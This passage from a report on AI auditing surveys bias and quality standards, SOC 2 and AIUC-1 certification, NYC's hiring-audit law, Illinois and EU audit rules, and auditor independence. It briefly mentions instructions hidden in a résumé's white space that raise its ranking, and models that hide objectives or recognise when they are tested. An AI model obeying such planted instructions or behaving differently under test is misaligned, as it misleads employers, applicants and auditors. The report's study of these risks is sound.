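ISO and IEC have also published documents on measuring and reducing bias. ISO/IEC TR 24027, from November 2021, describes sources of bias and ways to measure it, including demographic parity and equalised odds. It is a technical report, which contains information but no requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it. ISO/IEC TS 12791, from October 2024, covers methods for reducing unwanted bias in systems that classify cases or predict numbers.

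For correctness, ISO/IEC TS 4213, first published in 2022, explains how to measure and compare the performance of classifiers. ISO/IEC 25059, from June 2023, defines a broader set of quality terms by adding properties such as robustness and the user's ability to control the system to an older software quality model. Its companion, ISO/IEC TS 25058, from January 2024, gives guidance on evaluating these properties.

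Auditors who follow these documents are more likely to calculate the same thing in the same way, but they still have to decide how many errors are too many for a given use. Wrongly flagging 2% of cases may be a nuisance in a spam filter, but it could ruin people if the system accuses benefit claimants of fraud.

IEEE 7003, a standard on algorithmic bias that the engineering association IEEE published in January 2025, focuses more on process. Developers record their decisions about bias in a "bias profile" and update it throughout the system's life. They also state which uses they designed and validated the system for. An auditor could discover from this record that a vendor tested its tool on warehouse jobs but sells it for finance jobs. IEEE 7003 doesn't set a single maximum gap between groups.

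The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published version 1.0 of its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Its four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. Under these, an organisation assigns responsibility for AI, works out what could go wrong in a particular setting, chooses measurements, and acts on the results. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* notes that the framework has no direct certification path. A vendor that calls itself "NIST-compliant" is usually reporting its own judgement.

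### Europe's first AI Act standard

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, including hiring tools, and leaves much of the technical detail to standards. In 2021, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee to write them. If the European Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a system built to that standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

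The first of these standards, EN 18286 on quality management, arrived in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) connects it to Article 17 of the Act, which sets quality-management duties for providers of high-risk systems. The standard became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission published its decision, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

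EN 18286 covers how a provider controls its documents, development and maintenance, so it is closer to 42001 than to a test of accuracy. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists risk management, data quality and human oversight among the subjects of other planned standards. A hiring-tool vendor can therefore already use EN 18286 to show that it manages quality properly, but it would need more than this standard to show that its tool meets the Act's requirements on accuracy or data.

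### What accountants add

Accountants give opinions on statements by a company's managers, usually at one of two levels of confidence. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute. The accountant gathers enough evidence to give a positive opinion, for example that the company's controls worked as described. Limited assurance takes less work, mainly interviews and comparisons of figures, and leads to a weaker statement, for example that nothing came to the accountant's attention to suggest that the controls had failed. The AI Assurance Levels proposed for frontier developers have four levels of confidence.

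Suppose the employer using the hiring tool states that a recruiter reviews every rejection. For limited assurance, an accountant might interview the head of recruitment and compare the monthly totals of rejections and reviews. For reasonable assurance, the accountant might also check 60 randomly chosen rejections for a record of the review. If all 60 have a record, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 5% on the share of all rejections that lack one.

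Such a record shows only that someone clicked "approve". The Claude Code users who approved almost every permission prompt would have left a nearly perfect one. To find out whether the recruiters notice mistakes, the accountant would have to include some résumés that the tool had wrongly rejected and see how many of those rejections the recruiters overturned.

The best-known assurance report for software companies is the SOC 2 report, in which a licensed accountant gives reasonable assurance about an organisation's controls over its information systems. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers how well they worked over several months. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria, which cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Security is compulsory, and the company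 chooses which of the others to include.

The SOC 2 criteria predate the current use of AI agents. The AICPA has proposed an update and is taking comments until 15 January 2027 (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, 2026). The accounting firm KPMG expects the changes to cover emerging technologies such as AI.

Accountants have professional licences, rules on evidence and long experience of checking controls, but they don't necessarily know how to test a language model. Their existing work also has problems. In the February 2026 issue of the *Journal of Accountancy*, accountants warned that the push for high-volume SOC work could reduce its quality and objectivity.

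### Pairing SOC 2 with tests of AI agents

In October 2026 the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that insures AI agents, announced a joint offering. It combines a SOC 2 examination with certification against AIUC-1, AIUC's own standard for AI agents. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

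AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls in areas including security, reliability and effects on society. AIUC tests the agent, and an audit firm examines the vendor's policies, records and controls. The certificate lasts 12 months, and the vendor must pass technical testing at least every three months to keep it, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from a company that sells AI agents. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists outside tests for harmful outputs, bias and deception among the requirements.

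Quarterly tests are better suited than ISO/IEC 42001's annual checks to products that change often. But a vendor that updates its agent every week will still release about a dozen versions between tests.

In August 2026, KPMG became the first of the four largest accounting firms to get an AIUC-1 certificate, for an internal platform called aIQ Capture. KPMG (2026) reports that the certification involved more than 900 technical tests, covering hallucinations (invented statements), attempts to insert unauthorized instructions, and other problems. The total doesn't show how many tests the platform failed or how many covered each problem. If 100 tests covered hallucinations and the platform passed them all, its true hallucination rate on similar inputs could still be as high as 3%.

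Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which product to certify and which tools and data to include. Some requirements on safety and society also call for judgement, and a vendor may be able to meet them with documents alone. Zeltser is more concerned that one company, AIUC, writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. AIUC also helps clients fix gaps before the assessment, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

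Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the joint offering a promising step but warns that customers can mistake a favourable but narrowly scoped report for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai heads Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC accredited, so the warning comes from someone with a reason to promote these audits.

### A government toolkit without a pass mark

Singapore's government launched AI Verify as a pilot in 2022 and released it as open-source software in 2023. A company can use it to test its own system for fairness, robustness and explainability, and to answer questions about its processes. The software then produces a report the company can show customers. A separate toolkit covers language models, and a 2025 pilot paired companies that use generative AI with specialist testing firms.

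AI Verify requires measurements of the system itself, which ISO/IEC 42001 does not. However, a company can run the tests without an outsider, on data it chose, and decide what result is good enough. The government does not guarantee that a tested system is free from bias.

| Standard or scheme | Object | Who assesses | Are outputs tested? | Numerical limit on bias or error? | How long the result lasts |
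|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of AI | Certifying body | Not normally by the certifier | No | Three years, with annual checks |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that certify against 42001 | Accreditation body | No | No | Depends on the accreditation |
| ISO/IEC documents on bias and quality | A model or system | Whoever applies them | Yes, if the user runs the tests | No | No certificate |
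| NIST framework | An organisation's AI risks | Usually the organisation itself | Recommended | No | No certificate |
| IEEE 7003 | Bias throughout a system's life | Usually the developer | Yes, by the developer | No | No fixed period |
| EN 18286 | A provider's quality management | For hiring tools, usually the provider | Not by the standard itself | No | No fixed period |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Controls over information systems | Licensed accountant | Not normally for accuracy or bias | No | Covers a past period, usually months |
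| AIUC-1 | A chosen AI agent and its controls | AIUC and an audit firm | Yes, quarterly | No general limit | 12 months |
| AI Verify | A chosen AI system | Usually the company itself | Yes | No | Applies to the version tested |

### One hiring tool, three results

Suppose the hiring tool has an impact ratio of 0.73 for women and misses 20% of qualified applicants, although the vendor claims it misses at most 15%. The vendor gets a 42001 certificate, completes the joint SOC 2 and AIUC-1 assessment, and runs AI Verify.

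An employer would learn from the 42001 certificate that the vendor has people responsible for AI risks and a working process for dealing with complaints. That is useful because a vendor without such a process would probably take longer to notice and fix a fault. But the employer would not learn either number, even though the auditors may have seen both in the vendor's files and been satisfied that a manager had reviewed them.

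The SOC 2 report would show whether the vendor protected applicants' data and controlled changes to its software. If it covered processing integrity, the accountant might also confirm that the tool scored every résumé completely and on time, but the tool could still give good candidates low scores. The AIUC-1 tests could reveal that instructions hidden in a résumé's white space raise its ranking, which neither 42001 nor SOC 2 would normally uncover. They might also find bias in the tool's responses to invented applicants, but calculating the impact ratio would require its decisions about real applicants to each job.

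AI Verify comes closest to measuring the two numbers, because it can compare error rates between groups. If the vendor supplied a representative sample with reliable ground truth, the report would show a false negative rate of about 20%, and the employer could see that the 15% claim was doubtful. But the vendor could get a lower figure by supplying easier cases or using past recruiters' decisions as the ground truth. It could also choose not to share the report.

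An employer with all three results would know a lot about the vendor and its security. It would still have to ask for the number of applicants and recommendations in each group for each job, which would fit on one page, and have someone independent check a sample.

### Can standards come before settled methods?

Some researchers consider AI auditing too immature for firm standards. In their review of system integration audits, Davis and colleagues found more than 28 distinct proposed approaches, from scorecards to simulations, and concluded that the growing literature did not mean the methods were mature. They excluded ISO and IEEE standards because these were either inaccessible or underdeveloped. Even finished standards can be hard to access. ISO charges 159 Swiss francs for the 31-page 42006, so a rejected applicant would have to pay to read the rules that the vendor's certifier followed.

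A premature standard can also give a bad measure official status. If a standard had required only an AUC above 0.75, without specifying how to identify sepsis, Epic's first sepsis model would have passed on the company's own figures, which relied on billing codes. Hospitals might then have had less reason to test the model on their own patients. A standard becomes slower to correct once contracts and laws refer to it.

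The case for publishing standards early is that companies are already selling these systems, and without standards buyers have little but the vendors' own claims. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) applies this reasoning in Europe. If the public enquiry on a draft has a positive outcome, the two bodies can skip the usual formal vote and leave comments for the next version. They call this exceptional and temporary. AIUC goes further and updates its standard every quarter. Fast revision helps a standard keep up with new attacks, but it means two vendors with AIUC-1 certificates may have met different requirements.

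The disagreement is easier to resolve if the parts of measurement are considered separately. Statisticians settled long ago how to draw a random sample and calculate a confidence interval, so standards don't need to wait for more research on those. More research won't settle which measure of fairness to use, because the measures conflict and the choice depends on whom the errors harm, but a standard can require the developer to choose a measure before testing and explain the choice. Methods for finding a hidden objective, or for telling whether a model has recognised that it is being tested, are still unreliable, so a pass mark for those would create more confidence than the evidence supports.

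A standard for hiring tools could already require a random sample of real decisions, counts for each group and job, and a limit fixed before anyone sees the results. Regulators or buyers could set the limit. Vendors would have good reason to object, since their products could fail to qualify for the certificate.

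## Which laws require audits, and how well have they worked?

New York City's Local Law 144 has required bias audits of hiring tools since July 2023, but it sets no limit on how unequal the results may be. It was the first law anywhere to require such audits for commercial software, so it has the longest record. Few employers have published an audit, and outsiders can't tell how many of the others are breaking the law. Newer rules in Illinois and the European Union avoid some of the New York law's weaknesses, but several of their main requirements have not yet taken effect.

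### What New York City requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The term covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a score, classification or recommendation that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. It excludes spreadsheets and spam filters.

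For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. The auditor must also report how many people the calculations leave out because their sex or race is unknown. The auditor may omit the impact ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must explain why.

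The employer then posts the results on its website, including the date of the audit, the source of the data, and each group's number of applicants, rate and ratio. It must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool, at least ten business days before doing so. The notice has to explain how to request an alternative, but the employer doesn't have to provide one.

The median can be a poor substitute for the cut-off that decides who gets an interview. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The impact ratio in the published audit would be 1. But if the employer interviews only the 200 applicants with the highest scores, and 140 of them are men, the ratio at that cut-off is 0.43.

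A bad result also has no direct consequence under the law. The city's rules include an example of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", in which Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. That figure comes from three women out of 12, so it is weak evidence of bias. But even if it came from thousands of applicants, the employer could publish it and keep using the tool, though other laws against discrimination would still apply.

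Auditors normally have to use records of the tool's real decisions, which may be pooled from several employers. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. Pooling makes audits cheaper, but it also lets an employer whose own applicants fare badly post a reassuring ratio based mostly on other companies' data.

### The employer decides whether a tool counts

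The city's final rules narrowed the phrase "substantially assist or replace" to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those reached by people.

Suppose two employers buy the same hiring tool. One gives the tool's score 60% of the weight and a recruiter's rating 40%, while the other weights them equally. Only the first needs an audit, although the tool may have as much influence at the second. If the recruiters there rate nearly everyone 7 or 8 out of 10, while the tool's scores range from 1 to 10, the differences between applicants' combined scores come mostly from the tool.

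Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, and they don't have to report that decision to anyone. In ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law*, a lawyer recalls that several clients put aside their audits after the final rules changed the definition of a covered tool in April 2023, explaining that their decisions had enough human involvement. Another lawyer says companies can reasonably argue that their tools help them process applications but do not outweigh other factors.

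Interviews with 16 experts and practitioners who work under the law suggest that this was common. *Auditing Work* (2024), by Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, reports the interviews and concludes that industry lobbying had narrowed the law's definition so far that most companies considered their tools exempt. Auditors also struggled to get data from employers and vendors. The study can show how companies avoid an audit, but it has too few interviews to estimate how many companies do so.

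The exemption is based on the assumption that a person who can disagree with the tool is an effective safeguard, but the experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt this. An employer could describe its procedure truthfully and still be mistaken about how much the tool affects its decisions.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators posed as job seekers and searched 391 employers' websites about five months after the law came into effect. They found 18 audit reports (5%) and 13 notices to candidates (3%). Consumer Reports' *New Research* reports 14 audits and 12 notices among 267 employers for the same study, but the share with an audit is again about 5%.

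These figures don't measure compliance, because some of the employers may not use such tools at all. Others may have decided that theirs fall outside the law, may be waiting for an auditor, or may have posted the audit where the students couldn't find it. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that a missing audit doesn't show whether the employer has broken the law. Galdon Clavell and Magaard's figure of fewer than 5% of covered employers probably comes from this study, but nobody knows how many of the 391 employers were covered.

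A later search found more audits, but few more from large companies. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) looked for every audit available by early November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had an audit, while more than 98% use some kind of hiring software, according to an industry report. The gap between these figures doesn't measure violations, because much of that software may be outside the law and not all of these companies hire in New York.

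Nearly all the audits in *Null Compliance* reported impact ratios above 0.8. That could mean most hiring tools treat groups fairly equally, but employers with bad results also have good reason to hide them. *Null Compliance* calculates that an employer could owe at most $547,500 a year for ignoring the law, assuming the top penalty of $1,500 every day. A discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, and a published audit could help the people suing. Lawyers may therefore advise clients that it is safer to publish nothing, as Consumer Reports explains.

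Suppose 100 employers use covered tools and 30 of the audits show a ratio below 0.8. If those 30 employers publish nothing and half of the other 70 publish, the public sees 35 audits with no failures, and a researcher who had only those audits would conclude that failures are rare. Pooling data from different jobs, which hid failures in the pymetrics data, could create the same impression even if no employer withheld its results.

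Some employers responded to the law by giving up AI hiring tools, even though the city wasn't enforcing it, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). It isn't clear that applicants benefited. The law doesn't require anyone to measure the bias of the recruiters who replaced the tools, and *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced discrimination or increased it.

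### The State Comptroller audits the city

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a report on the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The report concluded that the department had no effective system for enforcing the law, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

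The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The problems concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and whether the results were properly posted, as Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

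All 32 companies had already published an audit. The department took their names from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. The comparison therefore shows that the city missed problems among employers that had made some effort to comply, but not how many employers failed to publish a required audit. No tribunal has confirmed the 17 potential violations.

The department relied mainly on complaints, and it received only two about these tools in the two years, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026). To find out why, the Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and only three reached the department. The 95% confidence interval for the share of calls that get through is about 5% to 57%, so even at the upper end, more than four in ten would fail. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused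 of breaking the law.

Better call routing would solve only part of the problem. Applicants who get no notice are unlikely to know that software was involved, so the employers that ignore the law most are the least likely to attract complaints.

The department's commissioner at the time had already told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the task (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She described its approach as "education-first". The city's technology office was available to help, but the Comptroller found that the department had seldom used it to decide whether a tool was covered.

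The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, closer reviews of published audits, and demonstrations of the tools where useful. According to Timko and Schmidt, whose consultancy sells bias audits, the department declined to study why complaints were so rare, to create a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations that the Comptroller had found. The department said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This defence is weak because it had looked for violations mainly among employers that had published audits.

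### Enforcement in 2026

The department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, may take a different view. He previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and took over in early 2026. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that his strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November client alert, reports that the department now has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. The law firm advises companies to list their automated employment decision tools before the department contacts them.

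A bill introduced in May would create an office of AI oversight inside the department, with an online portal for complaints. The office could recommend enforcement but couldn't impose penalties. The portal would help applicants who already suspect a violation. Actively looking for employers that have published nothing would be a bigger change, since the department refused to do that under its previous leadership.

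More enforcement funding alone won't settle which tools the law covers. To prove a violation, the department would have to find out how much weight an employer gives the tool's output, perhaps by reading internal instructions or watching recruiters work. A definition based on what the tool does, such as ranking or rejecting applicants, would be much easier to check.

Other states have borrowed parts of Local Law 144 without its audits. Connecticut's SB 5, which takes effect in October 2027, requires notices instead of bias audits. A court may still consider evidence of anti-bias testing in a discrimination case. Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect and required them to tell employees when they use AI. Both laws give employers a reason to test their tools, but neither requires them to publish the results.

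### Illinois and the frontier developers

In July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed a separate Illinois law that requires audits of frontier developers. California and New York already had safety and transparency laws for these developers, but Illinois was the first state to require an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its audit requirement applies to developers of such models whose revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The requirement begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

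These thresholds leave less room for interpretation than New York City's definition. A developer can't avoid an audit by saying that a person makes the final decision. From January 2027, it must also file a disclosure statement with the state, which will help outsiders find out which developers must be audited.

The auditor must have experience with specialists in frontier safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. But the developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying, which could make it harder for the auditor to support a critical finding later.

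The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the part of the Act that requires a safety framework. In this document, the developer explains how it assesses and addresses catastrophic risks, such as its AI helping someone make a biological weapon. Because the developer sets its own thresholds for these risks, an auditor could find that it followed a weak framework perfectly, much as a certifier can approve a vendor that sets a low minimum for its impact ratio.

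The same part of the Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so on a plain reading the auditor has to check those statements too. That could make the audit considerably more demanding, because judging whether a statement such as "the risk is very low" is misleading means examining the evidence behind it. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how difficult that is.

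The audit report must describe the auditor's methods, any conflicts of interest and any material departures from the Act. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer can remove trade secrets and information that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The Attorney General can also ask for the report, but the developer may redact that copy too.

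An earlier version of the Illinois bill, the engrossed text, caps the penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the Attorney General can bring a case. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. Brundage and colleagues estimated that an audit with moderate assurance would cost at least $1 million, so a first fine might cost a developer no more than the audit. The damage to its reputation from openly refusing an audit may deter a developer more than the fine.

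### California's registry and a federal pledge

California's SB 813 provides for independent verification organisations, state-approved private bodies that would check AI against safety criteria. In its 2025 form, the bill would have given developers some protection from lawsuits over injuries if one of these bodies had certified their models. Such protection encourages companies to seek verification voluntarily, but also to look for the most lenient verifier, so the scheme depends on how strictly the state supervises the verifiers.

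AB 1405 provides for a public registry of AI auditors by 2029 and a way to report misconduct by registered auditors. Only auditors who carry out what the measure calls a "covered audit" must enrol, so a buyer can't assume that everyone who offers AI assessments is registered. A registry like this would have helped in New York City, where Groves and colleagues found wide disagreement about who counted as a legitimate auditor. But registration doesn't show that an auditor is competent unless the state tests for competence first.

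At the federal level, the White House accord of September 2026 is a voluntary pledge, and a company that abandons it faces no legal penalty. Anthropic and the other companies that joined promised to use external auditors or evaluators, but the accord doesn't define an auditor. A company could keep the promise with a three-week test through an API or with a team that works inside the company for a year.

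### When Europe requires an outsider

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to complete a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before they sell the system. For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and education, providers do this assessment themselves. A hiring-tool vendor, for example, checks its quality management and technical documents, signs a declaration that the tool complies, and registers the tool in an EU database. No outsider has to examine the tool before it is sold, although national authorities can investigate it later.

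The rules are stricter for biometric systems, such as software that identifies people by their faces at a distance. The provider can assess its own system only if it has fully applied the official European standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. If those don't exist, or the provider has applied only some of them, it has to use a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. For biometric systems used by police or immigration services, a public authority acts as the notified body.

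AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices, goes through the existing approval process, and the notified body checks the AI requirements at the same time. This would usually include sepsis warning systems, so a hospital in Europe could expect an outsider to have examined one before it went on sale. An employer buying a hiring tool could not expect the same.

These obligations are not yet in force. The EU's 2026 revisions postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay gives standards bodies time to finish their work, but it leaves job applicants without the Act's main protections for another 16 months.

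For general-purpose models, the Act relies more on the regulator than on a private auditor. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents and evaluate a model, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. It can request access to the model through an API or to its source code. It can also require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

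The provider doesn't choose these examiners, and they can check more than whether it followed its own framework. But the Commission decides when to use its powers, so a model may never get an outside evaluation. Illinois will require an audit every year, even if no one suspects a problem. The two approaches complement each other, since a yearly audit could help a regulator decide where to look more closely.

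### What yearly audits of platforms have found

Europe's Digital Services Act already requires yearly audits of online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The companies must pay an independent auditor to check whether they meet the Act's obligations, which include assessing the risks of the recommender systems that choose what users see. The European Commission designates the companies by name, so a missing audit is obvious.

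For each obligation, the auditor's conclusion is positive, positive with comments or negative. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. Most of the first reports, published in late 2024, had a negative overall opinion even though the auditors judged the platforms met most of the obligations.

The overall opinion is not very informative, because a platform that meets 49 of 50 obligations gets the same opinion as one that meets 10. Readers have to compare the individual conclusions, which is difficult because auditors had no settled method for judging whether a company had met a broad obligation, such as adequately reducing a risk to society. One auditor may accept a documented process, while another wants evidence that the risk fell.

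Still, these audits produced unfavourable findings that the companies had to publish, which has seldom happened under New York City's law. A platform must also explain within a month how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't. An outside auditor can then check at the next yearly audit whether the platform followed them.

There is less evidence that the audits lead to penalties. The Commission imposed its first fine under the Act, €120 million, on the social network X in December 2025. It had opened that case two years earlier, before any platform had published an audit, so it didn't need one to identify the case. The audits may help the Commission choose later cases.

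| Law or pledge | What is checked | Who checks it | What the public sees | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | Differences in a hiring tool's results by sex and race | Independent auditor, every year | Rates and impact ratios | Since July 2023 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Whether a large frontier developer complies with the Act's safety rules | Independent auditor, every year | Summary and redacted report | From January 2028 |
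| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | AI safety, and who may audit | Verification organisations and enrolled auditors | Registry of auditors | Registry due by 2029 |
| White House accord | Left to the companies | Undefined external auditors or evaluators | Left to the companies | Since September 2026, voluntary |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Compliance with the Act before sale | Usually the provider; sometimes a notified body | A database entry for most listed uses | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
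| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Compliance and serious risks | The Commission or experts it appoints | Depends on the case | Powers since August 2026 |
| EU Digital Services Act | A large platform's compliance with its obligations | Independent auditor, every year | Audit report and the platform's response | First reports in late 2024 |

### Too many rules, or too little in them?

Software companies object that each new law adds to a patchwork of duties. A vendor that sells its hiring tool across the United States has to support yearly audits in New York City and notices in Illinois. From October 2027, its customers in Connecticut will also have to disclose the tool's trade name and where its data came from. Levi and colleagues raise the same concern about the state laws on frontier developers. The burden falls hardest on small vendors, which may need a lawyer to tell them which rules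 apply.

Supporters of state laws reply that the federal government has left a gap. When Pritzker signed SB 315, he said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling to, according to Capitol News Illinois. To limit duplication, the Act allows the state to let developers comply with a federal rule instead if that rule requires equivalent audits and incident reports. A voluntary pledge that doesn't define an auditor probably wouldn't qualify.

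The objection is stronger for notices than for audits. Among the American laws described here, only New York City's requires a bias audit and only Illinois's requires an audit of frontier developers, so a company is unlikely to face two conflicting audits of the same thing. If other states add audit requirements, they could ask for the same evidence, such as counts for each group and job, even if they set different limits.

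Civil society groups, by contrast, complain that the audits cover too little. Local Law 144 requires tests for bias by sex, race and ethnicity but not by age or disability, and it doesn't require a test of whether the tool can identify good workers. In a comment published by the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, asked the city to set standards for auditors and consider all marginalised groups. Gerchick and colleagues note that even some auditors who have done this work say the audits don't fully evaluate hiring tools.

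SB 315 is narrow in a different way. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model that gave harmful medical advice to thousands of people one at a time would probably fall outside the audit.

One argument for a narrow audit is that it is cheaper and easier to compare and enforce. Employers already report their workers' sex and race to the federal government in standard categories, but many have no reliable data on applicants' disabilities. New York City's rules set only a minimum, so an auditor can test for more, but an employer has little reason to pay for extra tests that might give a future plaintiff evidence.

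The reply is a good reason to start with a few measurements, but not to leave out easy ones. New York City could require results for each job and at the employer's real cut-off score without collecting new information about applicants. It could also require a short statement from every employer that uses software to rank or reject applicants, even if the employer considers its tool exempt. That would give the department a list of employers to check, which it has lacked since the law took effect.

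## Can an auditor be independent of the company that pays?

New York City, Illinois and the EU's Digital Services Act all require an independent auditor, but they let the audited company choose and pay the auditor. Even an honest auditor hired this way has a reason to please the client. In the best experiment on this problem, in the Indian state of Gujarat, pollution auditors made about 80% fewer false reports of compliance when factories no longer chose or paid them and someone re-checked their work. AI auditors could copy much of this system for hiring tools, but less of it for the most capable models.

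### How a company can influence an auditor

Payment is one of at least five things that can compromise an auditor's independence. An auditor who needs a company's fees may avoid upsetting it. If the company chooses the auditor, it can replace a strict one with a lenient one. The company may also decide what the auditor examines and whether anyone else sees the results. An auditor who once advised the company may have to judge its own advice.

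An auditor can be independent in some of these respects but not others. Eticas reached critical conclusions about the child-welfare system in Latin America, but the institutions that commissioned the audit controlled its publication and never released it. ProPublica needed nothing from the company that sold COMPAS, so it was free of all five kinds of influence, but it had no access to the software's internals.

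A vendor's control over the scope of an audit is easy to overlook, because a narrow audit can mislead people even if every statement in it is true. Suppose a hiring tool rejects everyone with a long gap in employment, then scores the remaining applicants, and the vendor hires an auditor to examine only the scoring. Of 500 men and 500 women who apply, the first step rejects 50 men and 200 women. The tool then recommends 135 of the remaining 450 men and 90 of the remaining 300 women. The auditor can correctly report that the scoring step recommends 30% of each group, although the tool as a whole recommends 27% of the men who applied and 18% of the women.

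The auditor correctly reports an impact ratio of 1 for the scoring. Among all applicants, however, the tool recommends 27% of men and 18% of women, a ratio of 0.67. The vendor can truthfully advertise that an independent auditor found no difference between men and women in its scores, and many customers will assume this covers the whole tool. Paying the auditor from another source would not have helped unless the auditor could also widen the audit's scope.

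The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American nonprofit, sees the same weakness in public policy. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* argues that New York City's hiring law appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. CDT says outside assessment works only if it examines the most important ways AI causes harm and the harms that affect people most, and if it does not protect AI companies more than it protects the public. An auditor with no financial ties to a company could still fail all of these conditions if a law or contract directed it to the wrong question.

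### The Gujarat pollution audits

Since 1996, Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to hire outside auditors, who measure the plants' pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and it could lose its certification for filing false reports. But the plants chose and paid their auditors, often less than the measurements cost to take, which suggests that some auditors did not take them.

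Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested another system with the regulator. They took 473 plants in two industrial regions, randomly moved 233 to the new system for two years and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four features:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), while plants under the old system reported paying an average of 24,000.
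- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the colleges' earned more.

Towards the end of the trial, the colleges also re-checked some plants under the old system. For fine particles in boiler smoke, the auditors at those plants had reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%.

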